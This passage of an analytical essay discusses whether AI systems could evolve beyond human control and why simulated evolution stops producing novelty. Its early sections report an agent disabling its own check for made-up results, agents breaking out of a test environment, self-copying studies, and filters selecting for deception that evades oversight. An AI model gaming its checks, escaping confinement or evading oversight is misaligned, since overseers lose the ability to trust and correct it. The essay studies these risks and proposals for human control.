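In biology, useful variation arises through chance mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems could also inherit what earlier ones had learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance after an early theory of evolution. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists other shortcuts they describe. Systems could exchange modules, as bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance, and a language model could search public software libraries for useful code.

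Lo and Zhao's model gives an idea of how much difference this could make. In their imaginary world, every individual chooses between actions *a* and *b*, and in any generation only one of them works. Action *a* works with probability p. Individuals who choose correctly leave m offspring and the rest leave none. If a share f of a lineage chooses *a*, the lineage's expected growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

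log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Growth is highest when f = p. (A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* was the right choice.) With any other f, the lineage falls behind the best possible one in every generation by

p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Suppose the environment changes so that p becomes 0.8, while almost everyone still has f = 0.5. Their growth rate, measured in natural logarithms, is 0.193 per generation lower than that of a lineage with f = 0.8, so that lineage typically gains on them by about 21% each generation. If it starts as one individual in a million, natural selection takes about 72 generations to bring it to half the population. If it starts as one in a billion, this takes about 108 generations.

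Adaptation can be faster when individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, because it doesn't depend on a rare lineage spreading. If, for illustration, each generation closes half of the remaining gap, f goes from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.725 and 0.7625, and the loss falls from 0.193 to 0.004 in three generations. In Lo and Zhao's fastest case, agents also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. The benefit of trying n variants grows roughly as 2 log n when the problem is easy, and levels off when it is hard. The ranking of these cases holds only if the learning is effective enough.

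Fast learning is less useful if agents judge their variants by the wrong standard. If their test favours f = 0.6, trying more variants will get them to 0.6 sooner and their test scores will keep improving, but they will go on losing 0.092 per generation. In the model, natural selection can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly. That should not be reassuring in the case of AI, because selection favours whatever reproduces best, which may not be what people want.

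Lo and Zhao did not measure any real AI systems, and two actions with fixed odds are a long way from the problems a real agent would face. They credit the basic idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who predicted that artificial organisms would evolve much faster than living ones by passing on acquired traits. (This is the Doyne Farmer who had advised Ray to use a virtual machine.)

### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

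Müller and colleagues think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry disagrees, because people wrote the tests that determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right about this system. Even the agent that disabled its own check for made-up results came from flawed selection by people, not from evolution outside their control.

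Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder case because, Müller and colleagues argue, no single breeder controls them. A company may select for docility, but later users may select for engagement, offensive ability or getting past filters. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. He points out that dog breeds came from thousands of people making separate decisions, and argues that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish. If someone breeds an AI for a harmful purpose, Boudry holds that person responsible.

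I find the filters hard to fit into Boudry's account. A filter removes the agents it catches and leaves the rest, so it favors agents that can get past it without anyone having to choose them, as in natural selection. His claim that AI companies select against deception by retraining any model that shows it has the same problem, because they can only retrain away the deception they notice.

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. They also cited Palisade's study and the larger Fudan study, the latter as a case of copying without an explicit request. They acknowledged that this copying did not result from evolution, but said it could make uncontrolled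 evolution possible.

Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But mistakes can spread much faster with AI, because a company can put a new model into millions of conversations in a day, while a mistake in a litter of puppies stays local for a while.

Readers of the same essay brought up the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack doesn't fit well with Boudry's view that AI systems have always been fully domesticated, but it is also a poor example of going feral, which requires a population that keeps reproducing and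 passing on its differences.

### If some AI systems did go feral

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. A reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, and AI systems might do the same.

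Boudry also expects selfish drives to take thousands or even millions of generations to evolve. At three days per generation, a thousand generations would take about eight years. Inherited learning might shorten that time considerably, but nobody knows by how much.

Müller and colleagues reply in effect that a replicator can do enormous damage without being clever or selfish in any human sense. The rabies virus manipulates mammals' behaviour. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier microbes. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots that evolve could do serious harm even if they were only as intelligent as animals, especially in large numbers.

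Whether self-replicating AI would be more like a parasite or like cyanobacteria depends on what it needs from us. A parasite that kills every host dies too, while cyanobacteria could survive without the microbes they poisoned. People still make the chips, supply the electricity and repair the machines, and The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues themselves count self-maintenance as a threshold AI has not crossed. For now, a feral AI would be closer to the parasite. This dependence makes extinction less likely, but the AI could still do a great deal of harm.

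### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in evolution, in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humans. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that a different transition may occur, in which people and AI come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on the two together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells, and calls the idea speculative.

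Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that some major transitions change only how information is stored and passed on, while others also create a new unit of selection. Mutual dependence would not be enough to make human-AI pairs such a unit. Children would have to inherit their parents' AI along with their genes, and some pairs would have to leave more descendants because of the combination. Today millions of people use the same few models and replace them every few months, so families have almost nothing to inherit. Selection on such pairs would also move at the speed of human generations, far slower than anything else in this debate.

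Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) accepts that a true human-machine symbiosis would count as a major evolutionary transition. But it finds the current evidence for any such transition weak, because growing complexity and teams of cooperating agents also occur in ordinary evolution.

### Keeping reproduction under human control

Müller and colleagues recommend above all that humans keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". People would have to approve any step by which a system deploys or hosts itself. Developers would record and review adapters and merged models as if they were genetic material, and routinely test for deception. Rana and Singh would add signed versions that can be revoked, independent logs and shutdown tests planned in advance.

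Müller and colleagues justify their demand partly by the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts this principle because it tends to make people overlook the benefits lost by doing without a technology, and he blames it for needless opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The disagreement makes little practical difference here, since he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. People would lose little from such a ban as long as companies could still run many copies of a model on their own computers.

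It may not be enforceable. A company can control what runs in its own data centre, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and a signature only helps on machines that check it. Control over AI copying is therefore already incomplete, and by Müller and colleagues' own argument, incomplete control favours whatever escapes it.

But that argument applies only where there is heritable variation, so controlling what copies inherit may matter more than preventing every copy. An escaped model that couldn't alter its weights, or pass on its notes and tools, would be a serious nuisance, but it would not get better at surviving each time people removed some of its copies. Before an escape, records of adapters and merges help developers control what copies inherit. Afterwards, the records would mainly help investigators work out where the model came from. Nobody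 could stop an escaped agent from keeping notes, so the remaining option is to secure the computers it could run on. Anthropic urged stronger security for the poorly protected ones, which would help whether or not the copies were evolving.

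## Why simulated evolution stops producing novelty

A population of escaped AI agents would become steadily harder to remove only if it kept evolving new ways to survive. Evolution in computers has rarely kept producing novelty. Russell Standish observed in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) that Tierra and Avida produced a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out, and he asked what was missing. Researchers have proposed at least five answers, and more than one may be right. Tim Taylor's *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) combines several in a list that includes a medium with room for practically unlimited diversity and a "drive for continued evolution".

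### Too few possible forms

If a world allows only a limited number of forms, evolution will eventually reach one that no other can beat, and that form will take over. Hiroki Sayama, who built Evoloop, argued in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018) that individuals should therefore be able to combine into groups that reproduce together. A world with 1,000 types of individual has 500,500 possible pairs and about 167 million possible trios, and larger groups add still more possibilities. He calls this increase a "cardinality leap", after the mathematical term for the size of a set.

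The difficulty is that a programmer then has to score groups of every possible size. Sayama used a hash function, a standard routine that turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. In his model, Hash Chemistry, particles of 1,000 types drift around a square. The software repeatedly picks a random group of neighbouring particles, hashes the list of their types to get a number h, and calculates a score:

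f = (h mod 100,000) / 100,000

Suppose a group of types 17 and 402 hashes to 8,361,274,915. The last five digits give f = 0.74915. The software deletes the group with probability 1 − f, or about 25%. It adds a copy with probability f × (1 − n/100), where n is the number of nearby particles. With 20 nearby, that probability is about 60%.

In 50 runs of 2,000 steps, all 1,000 types of particle soon appeared. New types of reproducing group kept appearing at a nearly steady rate, and the average group grew. Sayama then replaced the hash with a new random number for every test, so no group was reliably better than another. All 100 populations died out. When he raised the average random score enough for populations to survive, groups stopped growing, but about three times as many new types of group appeared as in the original model. Sayama takes both differences as signs of selection in Hash Chemistry.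 The second is also a serious objection to counting new types, since the count was higher when nothing could adapt.

A faster version, which Sayama (2024) describes in *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, has no space and makes groups compete in pairs. The groups' average size at step t closely followed the curve 1.48 × ln t − 5.8, which has no upper limit but rises very slowly. On this curve, the average is about 5.5 particles at step 2,000, and reaches 10 after roughly 43,000 steps and 20 after 36 million. Growth this slow would count as bounded by Bedau and colleagues' standard. Some of the growth may also come from the mutation rule, which removes each particle with probability 4% and doubles the whole group with probability 20%. This makes mutants about 15% larger on average before any selection. One type of group also usually dominated, which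 reduced diversity.

*Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry* (Sayama, 2024) restored diversity by returning to a grid, where connected patterns of cells compete. For each contest, the software picks two occupied cells at random and copies the higher-scoring cell's pattern over the other. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) changed these contests in two ways. First, it restricted them to nearby patterns, which helped larger patterns evolve. Second, it decided some contests by a hash of both patterns together, so A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A. The number of different patterns was highest when about 40% of contests used this combined hash.

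Horiguchi and Sayama also tried larger grids, using the original contests. On grids up to 300 cells wide, patterns stayed at two or three cells for 20,000 steps, although new arrangements kept appearing. Just above that width, some runs produced a giant that filled about 65% of the grid. A pattern with a share p of the occupied cells takes part in 1 − (1 − p)² of contests, so one with 10% of the cells takes part in 19% and has more chances to be copied. On small open grids, the edges limited how far patterns could grow. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, giants took over in 29 of 30 runs, including nearly all those on small grids.

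A vast range of possible forms is therefore not enough to sustain novelty, since one structure can still crowd out the rest. Tierra had already suggested this. Its 32 instructions allow 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, programs of the ancestor's length, yet it still stopped producing novelty. The range does matter in some systems, such as the first POET, which used up its combinations of obstacles. Sayama says in an interview, *The Art of Making Things Evolve*, that nobody has truly achieved open-ended evolution yet.

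### Too static a world

Populations may also stop changing because they have adapted to a world that offers them nothing new. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions for avoiding this:

- Organisms must do something non-trivial before they can reproduce.
- New organisms must create new ways of doing it, as trees made giraffes possible.
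- Organisms must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- Nothing in the way the software represents organisms should limit their size or complexity.

They built a world called Chromaria to test such conditions, starting with the second. Its coloured creatures start in the middle of a white area with a coloured border, and each gets one attempt to "plant" itself somewhere that matches its own colours. The software sorts the pixels of the creature's body and the pixels its sensors detect into eight colours. It then adds up the differences between each colour's share of the body and its share of what the sensors detect, and the attempt succeeds if the total is below 1. For example, a creature that is 60% magenta and 40% blue might detect ground that is 30% magenta, 30% blue and 40% white. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so it can plant itself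 there.

Planted creatures remain as part of the scenery, so their colours create new places for others to plant. Creatures don't compete, and every one that plants successfully gets to reproduce.

In the control runs, creatures could not see one another, so they could find matches only in the original border and background. Soros and Stanley ran each version ten times for 50,000 reproductions, with five runs from each of two ancestors. The population spread and diversified in all the standard runs but in none of the controls. The creatures' routes also varied more in the standard runs. The average variance in position was 1,273 for one ancestor and 1,579 for the other, compared with 380 and 625 in the controls.

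This experiment is good evidence that creatures in Chromaria need to create opportunities for each other. It is weaker evidence of open-endedness, because varied routes don't show that new kinds of behaviour will keep appearing. Standard runs from one of the ancestors consistently ended in similar rings, with mostly black creatures around the middle. The experiment also did not test the other three conditions.

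Changing the physical surroundings may matter less. In *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, Pichler (2009) found that how simulated agents reproduced affected the diversity of their behaviour, while energy supply and obstacle density made little difference. This fits Soros and Stanley's view, since more food or obstacles do not by themselves give agents new ways to live.

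A fixed fitness function can also limit evolution, because it always rewards the same thing. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) gradually removed the external score from 12 populations over 10,000 generations. Agents still had to meet energy requirements that rose with genome length, and the software chose among the survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability. A regulator adjusted the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. When novelty fell too low, the software brought back old genotypes from an archive.

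Evolution stayed active in 7 of the 12 runs, meaning that at least about a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. Removing either the regulator or the archive raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%, though Sharma has not calculated the uncertainty of these figures. Complexity levelled off in every successful run, so populations without a single fitness score can keep changing and still stop becoming more complex.

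In another experiment, Sharma let agents release a lasting chemical into their surroundings. In ten control runs, agents used the same energy but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, the agents' actions were equally complex in both groups, at 0.068. Sharma's main measure of complexity was zero in both groups, so it was uninformative. The chemical changed the environment, but agents did not respond to it, so it apparently created none of the opportunities that Soros and Stanley had in mind. In a third experiment, Sharma gave new species some protection from competition. Genome size and the number of species began to differ from the controls, but Sharma tried only two random seeds for 500 generations.

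*Genesis* is a short paper about a few small experiments, and the phrase "without fitness functions" overstates what Sharma removed. A person still chose the three qualities used to select between survivors, and the archive restored novelty when it ran low. Removing the archive had a large effect, which suggests that the activity depended heavily on it.

### No new levels of organisation

A major transition adds new ways for organisms to vary. A single cell can only become a different cell, while a body of many cells can also change how many it has, how they are arranged and which ones reproduce. Sayama's groups of particles are a simple mathematical version of this idea, but the particles in a group do not specialise or maintain the group.

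Peter Turney argues in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited kind of evolution, but that endless evolution also needs fission (splitting), fusion and cooperation. *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life* (2019) supports the smaller claim that the fusion of organisms can be useful in a simulation, and acknowledges that open-ended evolution may need other conditions as well.

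Some digital organisms have come close to a transition. In *Task-Switching Costs Promote the Evolution of Division of Labor and Shifts in Individuality*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) evolved groups of programs in Avida and penalized programs for switching between tasks. As the penalty rose, groups increasingly evolved specialists that depended on signals or positions within the group. Many of these programs could no longer do their tasks alone.

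In *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* (2019), Moreno and Ofria gave simple digital cells an incentive to form groups, and groups of groups, by letting coordinated cells collect resources faster. The cells evolved to share resources and to leave reproduction to some members of the group. Some also evolved to die when they mutated, which protects a group from mutants that exploit it.

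These results are impressive, but people supplied much of the new level in advance. Goldsby and colleagues let whole groups reproduce, while Moreno and Ofria designed the incentive to unite and the basic strategies, and evolution adjusted the settings. Designing each new level doesn't show that evolution would produce the next one unaided. Forming a new level doesn't guarantee further novelty either, since Barricelli's numbers formed groups and one simple group still took over.

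### Too little computation

Evolution on Earth tested vastly more organisms than any simulation has. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) estimates the computation needed to simulate a billion years of evolving nervous systems. To finish in one year, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail each neuron requires. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

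Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, arrived at a figure within that range. She assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a small worm's, at 10⁴ operations per second. Nervous systems have existed for something like 10¹⁶ seconds, to the nearest power of ten, so the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

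For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training the language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach that figure in about 20 years.

Growth at that rate is unlikely to last that long. Suppose a run costs $100 million today and the price of an operation halves every two years. After 20 years each operation would be about 1,000 times cheaper, but a run 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large would still cost around 2 × 10¹⁹ dollars, which is more than 100,000 times the world's annual economic output.

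The figure of 10⁴¹ could also be wrong by a huge factor. It may be too high because people could select directly for what they wanted, whereas natural selection favors only reproduction. But the figure covers only activity in nervous systems, leaving out bodies, environments and the billions of years before the first neuron, so it may instead be too low.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a selection effect. Intelligent observers always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it failed to do so almost everywhere else. Standish notes that this effect applies to life on Earth but not to artificial life. If only one in a billion planets like ours produced intelligence, repeating evolution until it succeeded would take about 10⁵⁰ operations on average, not 10⁴¹.

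These estimates concern the evolution of intelligence, and a simulation might produce lasting novelty with far less computation. The most direct evidence that more computation helps comes from Geb, the world of neural-network agents that mate with and kill each other. In *Maximum Individual Complexity Is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) raised the limits on both the size of the world and the number of neurons per agent. The complexity of the most complex agents kept rising, but only with the logarithm of the scale. If a limit of 1,000 agents and 1,000 neurons gave a complexity of 3, a limit of a billion of each would give 9. When he raised only one limit, complexity levelled off.

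More computation can also fail to help. In some of Ray's Tierra runs, the programs stopped getting shorter, and running the simulation longer did not shorten them further. In Horiguchi and Sayama's model, larger grids let a single pattern take over.

### Misleading tests

Some simulations may keep producing novelty that the tests miss, or the tests may detect novelty that isn't worth having. Geb was the first artificial system to be classified as unbounded using evolutionary activity statistics. It also passed Channon's stricter version of the test. Pichler later used the original statistics to classify his own simulated ecosystem as unbounded.

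Yet Soros and Stanley point out that nobody claims any of these systems is as inventive as nature. Geb's agents, for example, had only five actions. The statistics also assume that persistent components are useful, which some researchers dispute. Even when that assumption holds, researchers can't tell from the statistics what the agents have invented. Pichler notes that Channon himself found Geb's behaviour extremely difficult to analyse.

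*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) shows how much the choice of statistic matters. The simulation, ToLSim, starts with random agents on a grid. Agents gain energy by eating others they can detect, and they clone themselves with mutations. Over time, the population splits into branches that look like species. De Pinho and Sinapayen counted each value of an inherited property as a separate gene, so "speed 3" and "speed 4" were different genes.

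They ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Total activity keeps growing | Yes in 8 runs, no in 4, unclear in 8 |
| Total and median activity keep growing after subtracting the shadow | No in all 20 |
| New adaptive activity stays above zero | No in all 20 |

Because of the subtraction, a run can pass the first test and fail the others. A gene that is present for 100 steps in both the real run and the shadow gains 100 points in the first test, but zero after the subtraction. If it is missing from the real run for 60 of those steps, its adjusted score is −60. Most of ToLSim's adjusted curves fell below zero.

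ToLSim may not be open-ended. But De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and they suggest that ToLSim might have passed the test if it had been applied to whole individuals or species instead of genes. A new combination of existing values could create a new way of life without adding a new gene.

The tests can therefore give both false positives and false negatives, but these errors cannot explain every case of stagnation. Ray could see without activity statistics that his shortest programs had stopped shrinking. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* proposes a new measure that scores a network by how long it spends in different repeating cycles. In its current form, the measure needs a fixed list of variables, so it cannot detect evolution that changes which variables matter.

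### Can software be an autonomous agent?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman think a similar limit applies to software itself. They argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that truly open-ended evolution requires organisms, because organisms make and maintain themselves. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, the enzymes help build the membrane, and both break down if this work stops. The cell therefore has a goal of its own, to keep existing, and can use whatever it encounters to pursue it.

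Roli and colleagues call such opportunities for use "affordances" and argue that nobody can list them all in advance. Kauffman's example is the engine block, which turned out to be rigid enough to serve as the frame of a tractor. Someone listing the properties of engine blocks for building cars might never have included that use. Roli and colleagues argue that a program can only work with the symbols and rules it was given, so it cannot discover new uses the way an organism can. On this view, neither evolved nor designed software is an autonomous agent, and more memory or faster processors would not make it one.

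The programs in Ray's Tierra copy themselves, but they don't build or repair the simulated processors that run them. Taylor points out that code does not decay unless someone builds decay into the world, which is why Ray needed a reaper to remove old programs. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* adds that Tierra has nothing like the selection of chemical processes that could support further evolution. Tierra's instruction set stayed the same however much the programs changed. Sharma now plans to let the physical rules of whole simulated worlds evolve, but a person would still decide which rules can vary.

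Functionalists reply that being alive, or being an agent, depends on how a system's parts are organised, not on what they are made of. If self-maintenance is what's missing, a programmer can add decay to a simulated world and see whether organisms evolve to repair themselves. In 1974 Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described a computer model with such decay. A catalyst produces the links of a membrane, new links replace those that decay, and the membrane keeps the catalyst inside. McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model in 1997 and found that it needed a rule missing from the published description. The model maintains itself in a simple way, but it doesn't evolve.

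The functionalist can also accept that nobody can list every use of an engine block. The programmer only has to supply the physics, as Ray did. He never listed "run a neighbour's copy procedure" among the uses of a program, but parasites evolved to do it. Roli and colleagues could answer that this was only a new arrangement of the same 32 instructions. But in chemistry, as Sayama puts it, about a hundred elements allow an essentially infinite number of molecules. If new arrangements of elements count as real novelty, Roli and colleagues would need to explain why new arrangements of instructions don't.

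Taylor considers the importance of self-maintenance for open-ended evolution an unsolved problem. The strongest argument that it matters is that a simulated membrane doesn't keep anything real in existence, because the computer runs the simulation and people maintain the computer. That is a good reason not to call a simulated cell alive, but it doesn't show that evolution inside the simulation must stall. Someone could at least narrow the question by running two versions of a world like Tierra, one of them with code that decays unless programs repair it, and comparing how long new forms keep appearing.
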